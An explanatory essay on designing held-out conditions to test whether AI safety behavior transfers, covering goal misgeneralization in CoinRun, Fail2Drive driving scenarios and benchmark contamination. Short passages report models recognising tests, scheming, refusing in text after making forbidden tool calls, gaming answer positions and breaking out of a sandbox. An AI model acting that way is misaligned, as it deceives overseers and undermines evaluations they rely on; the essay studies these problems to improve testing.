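# Designing held-out conditions that test whether safety behavior transfers

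## What a held-out condition is meant to prove

A held-out condition is a setting that evaluators keep out of an AI system's training and then use to test the system. It may be a town in a driving simulator, a kind of traffic situation, or a type of request to a large language model. Evaluators use such conditions to learn whether safe behavior learned in some settings also appears in others, which researchers call transfer. The result is evidence for a transfer claim, which is a claim that the system will behave safely across a stated range of conditions wider than those tested. The strength of the evidence depends on how the condition differs from training and on what happened to it before and during the test.

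### Ordinary hold-out and distribution shift

Most current AI systems learn from examples, called training data. For an agent, which takes actions as well as giving answers, these may be drives through a simulator or levels of a video game. An agent can do well on its training data by memorizing it, so developers set some examples aside as a test set. In an ordinary random hold-out, they shuffle all the examples, train on, say, 90% of them, and test on the rest.

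In a random hold-out, each test example is new to the system, but the test set as a whole resembles the training data because both come from one source with the same mixture of easy and hard cases. Statisticians call such a source a distribution. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) defines distribution shift as a difference between the probability distributions of the training and test environments. Actual use of a system usually involves such a shift, which a random hold-out excludes by construction.

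Suppose a company trains a driving agent in a simulator, on several hundred routes through one town, with parked vans and slow cyclists as the only obstacles. The company can hold out single items by keeping back a few routes, but this is the random hold-out again, because the agent has driven the neighboring streets many times. It can hold out a whole condition by testing in a second town with different junctions and road widths. Or it can hold out an environment family, meaning all the conditions that come from one generator, template or design idea. If one script placed every van and cyclist, then every obstacle in training was something slow or still in the agent's own lane. A child who runs out from between parked cars would belong to a family that the agent has never met, even in the town where it trained.

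Telling these levels apart takes some care. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested simulated robots at target speeds held out of training, but did not count this as a structural shift because a new speed is only a new parameter setting within the same family. It used that term only for a test with goals and obstacles near the edge of the map, after training had placed them mostly near the center. It also notes that an agent may reach a held-out goal location by interpolating between nearby training goals.

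For language models, the held-out condition is often a piece of software. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) presents a model that decides whether to execute an AI agent's proposed action, ask a human, or refuse. The model was trained on eight services and tested on a ninth, the mail system Mailu, whose tasks and tools never appeared in training. It chose correctly in 85% of cases on Mailu. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule that training and test sets should use different environments, not only different tasks.

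### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known demonstration that a random hold-out can miss a failure of this kind uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018). A character starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a number, the seed, so the supply is practically unlimited. The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. The generalization gap, the drop in performance from familiar levels to held-out ones, was substantial below 4,000 training levels and still noticeable at 16,000. Agents that met a new level in every episode did best, so this test suggests that the way to close the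 gap is to train on more levels.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed only the coin's position between training and testing. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still dodged enemies competently and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Getting the coin and running right had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned to run right. To test whether it was heading for the wall, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it got there, which ruled out that explanation.

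In goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its abilities in the new condition but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, whereas in a capability failure it would get stuck or die on the way.

Extra levels of the old kind, however many, would not have exposed the problem, because a coin-seeking agent and a right-running agent behave the same on all of them. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, traces the difficulty to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that the same observations can fit rival generalizations that differ only in what they predict for unexamined cases. A useful held-out condition is a case for which the rival generalizations predict different behavior.

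Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. A second team replicated the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. So the agent was able to learn the right goal, but the original levels did not distinguish it from the wrong one.

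The score from such a test can also overstate how well the behavior transfers. When Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels with displaced coins, their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The agent was mostly picking up coins that lay in its path, and the researchers found it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

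The wrong goal an agent learns is partly predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in small mazes, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then had every agent choose between objects in 276 pairings. Shape tended to matter more than color. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features that had no part in the second goal. A designer of held-out conditions therefore has to ask what coincided with the intended goal at every stage of training.

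Researchers have built language-model versions too. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct option was always in position A during training, and the model learned to choose that position. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first taught a small model to imitate two characters, one who answers questions under label A and refuses them under label B, and one who does the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers under label A only. Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on identical questions under label B fell from 0.40 to zero. They constructed this case deliberately and do not expect natural failures to look much like it, but it does prove that a model can improve under the training condition while failing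 completely under another.

### Five premises between a pass and a transfer claim

Suppose the driving agent passes its test in the new town. To claim transfer from that result, the company has to rely on five premises. Each comes with an example of a test that violates only that premise.

1. The condition differs from training in a way that matters, and a system can pass it by behaving safely. *Failure:* the claim concerns towns with repainted houses and the test town has them, but the agent steers by a laser scanner that does not register color.
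2. The content of the condition did not reach the system. *Failure:* a contractor left recordings of the test town in the folder from which the agent trained.
3. The system did not behave well because it recognized a test. *Failure:* every safety check in training began with the car parked at the curb, as the test does, and the agent drives gently only after such a start.
4. Nobody chose models, methods or conditions from results on the held-out condition. *Failure:* the team drives twenty versions of the agent through the new town and reports only the record of the best.
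5. The condition represents the ones that the claim is about. *Failure:* the agent passes in a dry town in summer, and the company claims that it is safe in snow.

Reynolds adopts the measurement theorist Michael Kane's principle that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not make up for weakness in another. Keeping the test town perfectly secret does not help the company if the town is the wrong one.

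A model can pass a held-out test because the test resembles its training data. In *TRACE* (2026), a model trained to judge the safety of AI agents' actions on one benchmark also got strong results on a second. The researchers concluded that the two benchmarks shared similar risk patterns, which made the transfer test close to an ordinary hold-out. An agent can also pass by doing almost nothing. On held-out racing maps in *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), a baseline agent had catastrophes in 2% of episodes, compared with 8% for the new method, but the baseline had hardly moved. Its average reward was about 0.10, compared with about 40 in training. A test of safe driving therefore has to measure progress as well as collisions.

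The same team had to fix a seed leak in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, before reporting held-out results on it. Contamination takes more forms and is harder to trace in language models trained on much of the web than in a simulator, where a leak like this is a defined fault that someone can repair.

*SafeBranch* (2026) shows that tasks can be kept out of training and still influence which model is tested. Its developers trained household agents on 78 tasks and kept all material from another 32 out of training. They then used those 32 both to choose which saved version of each model to keep and to report their in-distribution results. They did this for every method they compared, so the ranking of methods may well hold, but the scores are probably too high for all of them.

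Recognition is harder to rule out, because a system can recognize a test without writing anything that shows it. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic researchers suppressed internal signals in the company's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represented test scenarios as artificial. Misaligned behavior then increased in some cases. This means the unmodified model's scores were somewhat too good, but it doesn't prove hidden bad intent, since the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors.

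Whether a test matches the claim it supports is partly a question of validity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes construct validity (the test measures the intended property), content validity (it covers all the relevant aspects of that property) and external validity (the findings hold in other contexts). *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a safety layer developed for simulated merging traffic and then tested on highway, intersection and racetrack layouts. Collisions fell on all three, by differing amounts. The researchers present this as a stress test and do not claim universal transfer, which seems right for three layouts from one simulator.

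A much larger mismatch opens up when a language model gets tools, meaning software functions that it can call to move money or open records. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, put the same harmful requests to five models in plain chat and again with tools available. Their main measure counts only the requests that a model had refused in chat:

conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) ÷ (requests refused in chat)

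Under ordinary prompting, the rate ranged from 10% to 52%. The denominator includes only requests the model refused in chat, so the rate separates the failure to transfer from a general readiness to comply. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) had earlier found a starker failure in six other models, where the final text of some runs refused the request even though the model had already made the forbidden call. With explicit safety instructions in the prompt, 219 such cases remained. A chat test can satisfy the first four premises and still be a poor guide to either situation.

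### Why safety raises the stakes

All of this applies to any skill, but three things make it worse for safety. The first is that safety failures are rare. If the driving agent hits someone once in every 1,000 junctions of a certain kind, it is too dangerous to be on the road, yet it has about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of getting through a test of 200 such junctions without a collision.

Developers also train safe behavior directly, often against the failures that their tests found. A failure is then most likely to have disappeared in the tested condition, whether or not it persists elsewhere. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives an example. Deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts, cut scheming (covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend) about thirtyfold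 in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. The models also became more aware of their situation during the same training. The drop could reflect a real change in disposition, better recognition of tests, or some of each, and the thirtyfold figure alone is not enough to tell which.

Finally, a false pass conceals the problem the test was supposed to find. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal can be more dangerous than an incapable one, because it can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable agent causes only accidents. The capable agent also looks better in most tests. A car that stalls at every unfamiliar junction will get attention within a day, but one that drives smoothly and has learned to watch for vans instead of people may go unnoticed until someone steps into the road. A false alarm at least leads engineers to search for a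 fault, whereas after a false pass they have little reason to look, and the company may relax the supervision that would have caught the problem.

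## New places and new kinds of situation in driving simulators

To support a transfer claim, a held-out condition needs an informative shift, meaning that safe behavior should continue despite the change and a competent driver could still handle the situation. For example, a deer might cross the road when only pedestrians did so in training. Braking is still possible and correct, so if the agent hits the deer, its braking in training must have depended on some feature of pedestrians. An evaluator learns nothing from a scenario in which a child steps out three meters in front of a car traveling at 50 km/h, because any driver would hit the child.

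Shifts also differ in how far they take the agent from its training cases. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, the held-out target speeds fell between nearby training speeds, so an agent could interpolate between the behaviors it had learned for those speeds. A new kind of situation has no such neighboring cases. For example, an agent that has practiced with parked vans of every length has not practiced with a wall that completely blocks the road.

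Driving simulators let an evaluator change the place and the kind of situation separately. CARLA, the open-source simulator that most of this research uses, has a set of numbered towns with different road networks and a library of scenarios, which are scripted traffic situations such as a construction site in the lane or a pedestrian who walks into the road. An evaluator can hold out a town to test whether the agent can drive on unfamiliar roads, or hold out a class of scenarios to test whether it can deal with events it has never encountered.

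### Held-out towns

Khanzada and Kwon (2026), in *Dreaming Across Towns*, used reinforcement learning to train agents that drove from a single front camera. They trained the agents in Town05 and Town06 and tested them in Town03 and Town04, on six fixed routes per town. Every 10,000 training steps, they evaluated the agent on 20 drives in the training towns, and they kept the saved version that did best on these drives. The test towns therefore had no influence on which version they tested. They repeated the training five times for each method and gave every resulting agent 60 drives in each test town. Agents trained with the best method reached the goal in 36.6% of drives in Town03 and 85.6% in Town04.

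The 49-point gap between the two towns is much larger than the gaps between the leading methods. The best method led its closest rival by 7.1 points in Town03 and 3.1 in Town04. An evaluator who tested only in Town04 would have concluded that driving skill mostly transfers to new towns, while one who tested only in Town03 would have concluded that it mostly does not. The published confidence interval for Town03, 30.5% to 42.7%, covers variation between training runs but not between towns.

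A town average can also hide complete failures. One rival agent, trained on images with random changes in brightness, blur and noise, averaged 29.5% in Town03. It completed one of the six routes in 98% of attempts and another in 74%, but never completed the other four.

The researchers removed all other traffic and fixed the weather at a clear noon to isolate road layout. The scores therefore measure staying on the road and reaching the goal, not yielding or braking for people. Collision counts mean little in such a test. One variant had no collisions in Town03, but it drove at under 1 km/h and never reached a goal.

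It is also doubtful whether a competent driver could have passed every drive. The agents got no directions, but a drive counted as a success only if the car reached a specific goal. Khanzada and Kwon acknowledge that several maneuvers can look equally plausible at an intersection. A good driver might well take the wrong turn there, which would look the same as a failure to transfer.

Testing on new routes with familiar events is a milder version of the same test. Bench2Drive, a widely used CARLA benchmark, has 220 short routes built from 44 types of traffic interaction, and its latest version has new routes with the same 44 types. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a driving system on the new routes before revising the system for them, and describes this as a test of new layouts within the same interaction types.

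### Matched pairs in Fail2Drive

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) argue that CARLA benchmarks rarely measure generalization. Developers typically train their models on the same scenarios and the same small set of objects that the benchmarks use, so a high score may only reflect memorization. Their benchmark adds 17 new scenario classes. Its 200 routes average 219 meters in length and are set in Town 13, a map of about 100 square kilometers with suburbs, industrial districts and countryside.

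The 200 routes form 100 matched pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same location, starting points, traffic and goal, but one contains only what standard CARLA provides and the other adds the one shift under study. If a model passes the first and fails the second, an awkward junction or an unfamiliar street cannot be the reason, because both routes had it.

The new scenarios fall into four categories. Robustness scenarios add things a driver should ignore, such as a construction site beside the road or a picture of a child on a bus stop. Two visual categories change how a familiar problem looks. In lateral scenarios, the car has to steer around something, such as a parked car at an odd angle. In longitudinal scenarios, it has to slow down or stop, for example for an animal or a stop sign partly covered in snow. Behavioral scenarios require behavior that standard CARLA data rarely demonstrates,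 such as waiting at a road with both lanes blocked.

The rules forbid training on the benchmark's routes, scenario definitions or new objects, but allow pretraining on real driving data or large collections of web text and images. Gerstenecker and colleagues consider it impractical to trace what a model learned in pretraining, so they chose situations unlikely to appear in real driving datasets. The new classes are unseen in a fairly strict sense for a model that learned to drive only in CARLA, but for one built on a large pretrained model, "unseen" means only that nobody trained it on these scenarios.

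### Reading the size of the gap

The benchmark has two main measures. Success rate is the share of routes that the car completes without an infraction. Driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions. Gerstenecker and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either of them is low:

harmonic mean = 2 × driving score × success rate ÷ (driving score + success rate)

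They ran seven learned models, with three random seeds each. One was SimLingo, which combines a vision-language model with a single front camera. It succeeded on 79.3% of the ordinary routes and 55.0% of the shifted ones, so its generalization gap is 79.3 − 55.0 = 24.3 percentage points. The published tables give a relative change instead, for which *BLUE* (2026) provides the formula:

relative change = 100 × (shifted score − ordinary score) ÷ ordinary score

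For SimLingo this is 100 × (55.0 − 79.3) ÷ 79.3, or −30.6%.

All the headline figures for Fail2Drive are relative in this sense. Success fell by 22.8% on average across the seven models, which corresponds to a fall of about 15 points, from 63% of routes to 48%. The harmonic mean fell by 16.3%. The averages by category cover only the four models that did well on ordinary routes:

| Category | Safe response | Average relative change in harmonic mean |
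|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | Do something rarely shown in training, such as waiting | −53.6% |
| Visual, lateral | Steer around an unfamiliar obstacle | −33.6% |
| Visual, longitudinal | Slow down or stop for an unfamiliar reason | −7.2% |
| Robustness | Drive on as normal | −4.4% |

These models have apparently learned a fairly general response of slowing down for something ahead, but their steering around obstacles is much more specific to the obstacles in CARLA.

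Relative changes are misleading when the starting score is low. UniAD, one of the three weaker models, gained 84% under the lateral shifts, but its harmonic mean only rose from about 7 to 13, both very poor scores. Another weak model, Orion, lost the smallest share of its success rate, 11.5%, but still failed on more than half of the shifted routes. Anyone comparing models needs the score on each half of the pairs as well as the difference between them.

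### Checking that the routes are drivable

A scenario that every model fails may be impossible. To check this, Gerstenecker and colleagues ran an expert, a program that drives by hand-written rules and reads the exact state of the simulation. Its success rate was 97.0% on ordinary routes and 95.3% on shifted ones, so the shifted routes are drivable, with few exceptions.

The researchers had extended the expert's hand-written rules to cover the new scenarios, so its steady score is not evidence that such rules generalize better than learning. The expert also has information that a camera does not provide. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) modified the expert on which the Fail2Drive version is based so that it planned only around road users in the tested model's field of view. Its success rate on Bench2Drive was 81.8%, compared with 92.3% for the original, and they attribute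 part of the difference to the restricted view. A solvability check is more convincing if the expert gets only what the tested system can sense.

An expert's failure is weaker evidence than its success. Zhong and colleagues point out that their expert searches a limited set of maneuvers, so a safe one may exist outside that set.

Scoring rules need checking too. With snow or stickers on the stop signs, SimLingo's stop infractions rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. The car still recognized the signs but stopped farther from the line, which CARLA penalizes. This is a real effect of the shift, but it is much less worrying than failing to recognize the signs and driving through the junction.

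### Walls, blocked roads and missing cones

In the wall scenario, a large wall stands across the road and disappears after 60 seconds, so the driver only has to stop and wait. Four of the five walls carry a full-size photograph of a road. The harmonic mean of the four strongest models fell from around 100 on the ordinary routes to zero. SimLingo adjusted its planned path to the road in the photograph and identified a vehicle in it. The photographs do not fully explain the failures, since a score of zero means that the models also failed at the wall without one. TransFuser++ also drove into the walls, although it has a laser scanner, which a photograph cannot fool.

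In the blocked-road scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales close the road. The harmonic mean fell by 69.5% (again a relative figure) for PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, and by 26.7% for TransFuser++. In one recorded case, TransFuser++ correctly detected the vehicle ahead and still planned to continue at full speed. For these two models, the problem is more in decision than in perception. In training, a car could get past every obstacle, so neither model had an example of waiting for a road to clear.

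The construction-site tests come closest to the coin experiment. A construction site in standard CARLA has a warning sign and a row of cones, which a driver must steer around. Gerstenecker and colleagues removed one part at a time. Without the warning sign, the harmonic mean of TransFuser++ fell from 33 to zero, while SimLingo's fell only from 76 to 56. Without the cones, PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to zero, although the large sign was still blocking the lane and the model had the sign's exact position. Cones had always appeared with the obstruction in training, and PlanT 2.0 had learned to steer around cones. It made the opposite mistake in a robustness scenario, where it swerved widely around a mailbox that was on the center line but not in its way.

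Pairs from different scenarios support different conclusions. In the construction-site pairs, both drives contain a construction site, so the drop is due to the missing part. Walls and blocked roads have no familiar version to compare with, and the ordinary drive in each pair is the same stretch of road with nothing on it. A score near 100 on that drive shows only that the model can follow an empty road, and the drop combines the effect of an unfamiliar obstacle with the added difficulty of having any obstacle at all. Pedestrians walking in the lane are also paired with an empty road, so the 53.6% for the behavioral category probably overstates the effect of novelty alone.

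Each scenario also has few pairs. Seventeen classes share 100 pairs, or about six each, and a variant such as "cones removed" can have only a few. Even so, a fall from 100 to zero is hard to attribute to chance, but chance could more easily explain a fall from 33 to zero.

Zhong and colleagues later reduced the gap without training on any Fail2Drive scenario. They had SimLingo drive the standard CARLA training routes, with an expert taking over around its failures, and trained it further on the expert's corrections. Success on the shifted routes rose from 55% to 66%, while success on the ordinary ones hardly changed (79.3% to 80.0%), so the gap shrank from 24.3 points to 14. The new model slows down and stops at blocked roads, a scenario that the training routes do not contain. Zhong and colleagues suggest that it learned a general habit of slowing when something blocks its path. They also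 replaced the model's language component with another that performed comparably in early tests, so the extra training may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the result is good evidence that held-out classes can detect an improvement in general driving behavior.

### Recorded traffic sorted by risk

Evaluators can also create a shift without inventing new situations. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) re-sorted about 45,000 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of real traffic. Its models only predict where road users will go next, rather than drive. A self-driving car needs these predictions before it can plan.

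The method combines a function that characterizes each scene with a rule for choosing which scenes to hold out. For one of their three benchmarks, the researchers scored every scene for its safety relevance to the car that recorded it. For example, a scene in which several vehicles cut across the car's path scores high. They held out the top-scoring 15% for testing and trained on the rest. The test requires extrapolation because the held-out scenes score above the training range, but they contain no new kind of event.

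Averaged over five models, the collision rate rose by 25.6% in relative terms, from 4.9% of scenes to 6.0%. A collision means that a predicted path came within 25 centimeters of where another road user actually went. With a random split of the same data, the rate changed by only 0.2%, so a random hold-out would have missed the problem.

A held-out place can be unfamiliar but easy. In another of the benchmarks, Navarro and colleagues held out scenes with unusual road layouts, which were mostly long, straight corridors. The error in the predicted final position rose by 13%, but the collision rate fell by about 5%. An evaluator who looked only at collisions would have missed the shift.

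They also warn against ranking models by relative degradation. Under the safety split, the collision rate of AutoBot, a small model, rose by 45%, the largest relative increase of the five models. But it rose only from 2.2% to 3.2%, and AutoBot still had the lowest collision rate on the dangerous scenes.

This approach has an advantage over Fail2Drive in using real, unscripted traffic, but it lacks matched pairs. The held-out scenes are both less familiar to the models and more dangerous, and even a model trained on many of them would probably predict more collisions there than in quiet traffic. One could separate the two effects by training a second copy of each model on a random sample that includes dangerous scenes, then testing both copies on the same dangerous scenes.

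### Limits of the pairs

Each pair in Fail2Drive isolates one shift, so an evaluator can tell what caused a failure. However, the pairs give little information about combinations of shifts. A model might brake for a deer, and for a pedestrian who steps out from behind an unfamiliar object, but still hit a deer that runs out from behind such an object. Gerstenecker and colleagues regard robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the real world.

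Gerstenecker and colleagues have published the routes, a leaderboard and a toolbox for building more scenarios, so the scenarios are no longer secret. Publication made the later comparisons possible, but it also lets developers study the scenarios, as Huang and colleagues have done. Their system adds software to a driving model for tasks such as passing obstacles and merging. AI coding agents examined records of the system's drives and revised the added software, while the driving model stayed fixed.

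Across all 200 routes, ordinary and shifted, SimLingo succeeded on 67% alone and on 80% with the added software, before any revision on Fail2Drive. After the revision, the combined system succeeded on 92%. The 80% was measured on scenarios that had played no part in the system's development, whereas 68 of the 200 routes had been used for development before the 92% was measured. The benchmark's rules forbid training and fine-tuning on its scenarios, but do not clearly cover changes to the surrounding code alone.

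Huang and colleagues report results for the other 132 routes separately. On those routes, a different driving model, AutoMoT, improved from 69% to 95% with the revised software. But the 132 routes come from the same benchmark as the 68, and where a scenario class appears in both groups, they test the system in new places but not in a new kind of situation.

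## What "unseen" means for a model trained on most of the web

The second premise of a transfer claim is that the system was not trained on the content of the held-out condition. This is hard to check for a large language model, because outsiders can rarely search the training data. Even if the data contains no copy of a test prompt, it may contain the news story behind the prompt or thousands of prompts with the same structure.

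### Five kinds of contamination

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination by the remedy that fails to stop it. It first separates information that arrives in training from information that arrives during the test. It then divides the training cases by whether the information concerns the test item itself, the item's source document, a later event that settled the answer, or the pattern that such items share.

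| Type | What reaches the system | What closes it | What it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item, copied or reworded | Keeping the item private; removing copies from training data | – |
| Derivative | The document behind the item | Tracing sources; items that combine several sources | Keeping the item private |
| Temporal | The later outcome | Items about matters still open when training data end | Tracing sources, which predate the outcome |
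| Distributional | The shared pattern | Altering surface details and comparing scores; generating fresh items | Writing new items after training data end |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Clean and isolated test environments; reading transcripts | Every control on training data |

They had capability tests in mind, where the leak is a correct answer. In a safety test, the leak is anything that lets a system give the safe response without having the disposition the evaluator wants to measure.

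Direct contamination has already affected safety tests. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a project on better refusals, found that its training data contained 37 of the 440 base prompts in the refusal benchmark SORRY-Bench, because both drew on public safety datasets. It reported results on the other 403. The usual check is a search for shared runs of words. *InvThink* (2025) searched for any run of 13 words common to its training data and StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, and found none. Such a search misses reworded copies. Contamination can also raise scores. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model trained on three copies of six benchmarks scored 10.8 points higher on them, on average, than one trained only on clean data.

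The other types of contamination can occur even if the model has never seen a copy of the test. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea for one set of test conversations from a 2023 incident in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter to leave his wife. A web-trained model was probably trained on accounts of the incident and of why people objected to it. This is derivative contamination, and it would exist even if nobody had published the test conversations.

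For the temporal type, suppose evaluators want to know whether a coding agent checks unfamiliar software before installing it. They offer it a package that looked harmless until security researchers exposed it as malicious. If the agent's training data includes their findings, the agent can refuse the package from memory, and the evaluators will conclude that it is cautious when it may not be.

In distributional contamination, the test items are new but their form resembles the training data. For example, a model may have learned to refuse sentences that begin "Write a tutorial on how to". It will refuse every new test item with that opening, but may still help a user who presents the same request as a problem at work. To detect this, Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing in advance changes that preserve what the test measures, such as new names or a new framing, and reporting the score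 with and without them.

Acquired contamination happens during the run. An agent in a test of whether it will leak customer records might find the configuration file that lists which records are bait. An agent with web access might find the published benchmark. In July 2026, models under evaluation for hacking skills broke out of their sandbox into other organizations' systems, an extreme case that proves isolation can fail but not how often it does. Since each run can go differently, the authors of a benchmark cannot certify in advance that it is free of this type. (Angulo and colleagues treat a model's recognition of a test as a separate threat.)

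The categories are harder to apply than they look in the table. Two outside coders applied them to system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports, and often disagreed about the acquired type. Ten of their last eighteen disagreements about that type were over whether it applied at all. None of the 38 documents in the final count covered all five types.

### What a private test set protects

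Keeping a test set private prevents direct contamination. It also closes one route to acquired contamination, since an agent cannot find a test on the web if the test has never been there. Angulo and colleagues' claim that privacy prevents only the direct type is therefore slightly too strong, though it is partly true by definition, because they count an exposure as direct if holding the benchmark out would have prevented it. Even with a private test set, an agent can still find an answer left in the test environment or turn up the source document in a search.

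The claim is most useful as a warning about benchmarks that are half public. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) examines semantic duplicates, which are training examples that teach the solution to a test item in different words. The researchers searched part of the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, after its developers had filtered the data for test items. They found semantic duplicates for every item in one set of short programming problems and for 76% of the items in a set of contest problems. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

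They then split MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, into two halves of 125 items. They wrote four semantic duplicates of each item in the first half and mixed these 500 examples into a training set of 10,000. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the benchmark than copies trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the copy trained without duplicates got worse during training, but this didn't happen with the two Qwen models.

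The second half of MuSR was like a private test set whose public half had leaked, and scores on it still rose. MuSR consists of reasoning puzzles, and nobody has shown an effect this large for refusals. But an evaluator who publishes half of a set of safety scenarios should not assume that the private half is protected.

### How sketches stopped being unseen

Image recognition faced this problem earlier. For years, researchers trained models on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photographs, and tested them on sketches of the same objects. Sketches were a real shift because ImageNet contains very few of them. CLIP, a later OpenAI model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web, did far better on sketches than earlier models. Many researchers took this as evidence of robustness, but the web is full of sketches, so CLIP's training data probably included many of them.

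Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether near-copies explained the result. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet photograph and deleted every web image that was more similar to the sketch than that photograph was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. They retrained CLIP on the rest, and its accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would have scored about 14%. They concluded that close matches were not the main reason for CLIP's success.

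They also pointed out that their method could delete the sketches of dogs that resembled a test image and leave sketches of other animals in place. A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reported that at least 6.4% of the images in such a pruned dataset were still renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. To remove the whole category this time, they labeled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions, and kept 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs. CLIP trained on these images scored 17.8% on renditions, compared with 39.6% for CLIP trained on a random web sample of the same size. The model trained on photographs was slightly better on photographs.

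The first study removed something close to direct contamination, and the second removed distributional contamination, which mattered much more. Safety researchers who delete near-copies of their test prompts from the training data are removing only what the first study removed, so their model may still have trained on thousands of other prompts of the same kind.

Another response is to invent a condition that the web does not contain. The older benchmark ImageNet-C distorts photographs with blur, noise and compression errors, which are all common online. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) replaces these with six artificial distortions. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of tiny unrelated pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines.

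The researchers give three kinds of evidence that the new distortions are less familiar to web-trained models. First, they easily found web images that resembled the old distortions. Second, a large web dataset was about 70 from the new benchmark and 40 from the old one, by a standard measure of the distance between image collections. Third, models did worse on the new images. The third argument is the weakest, because a distortion can be hard simply because it destroys the picture, and the researchers had tuned the strongest levels until people or a standard model could only guess. To check that the task was possible, they also trained a model on the distortions, and it improved from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 25% to 67% on images covered with stickers.

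The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most of the distortions. Web-scale training can therefore produce real transfer, as well as scores that only look like transfer. However, the further a condition is from anything on the web, the less it may resemble the situations a system will encounter in use, and then the test violates the fifth premise instead of the second.

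### Measuring the distance from training data

When evaluators do have the training data, they can measure how far a condition is from it. The 2023 CLIP study used nearest-neighbor similarity. A model converts each example *x* into a list of numbers, its embedding *e(x)*, so that similar examples get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way. For a test item *t*:

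nearest-neighbor similarity of *t* = the largest value of cos(*e(t)*, *e(x)*) over all training examples *x*

Similarity to the closest web image predicted success to some extent. CLIP recognized 35% of the sketches whose closest image had a similarity of about 0.38, and 69% of those with a near-duplicate.

A training example's similarity to a test item is still an uncertain guide to what a model gained from it. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on the examples closest to MuSR that were not duplicates, its score hardly changed. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* that similarity to web data only weakly predicted accuracy after a model was trained further on other image styles. A better predictor was how closely the model associated the test image with its correct label before that further training,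 which reflects how well it had learned the similar examples and not just whether it had seen them.

The second method compares whole collections. Evaluators train a simple classifier to tell test prompts from training prompts and report its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random training prompt. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two sets perfectly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.964 for HEx-PHI, 0.978 for SORRY-Bench and 0.998 for AdvBench, compared with 0.503 for two halves of the paper's own training data.

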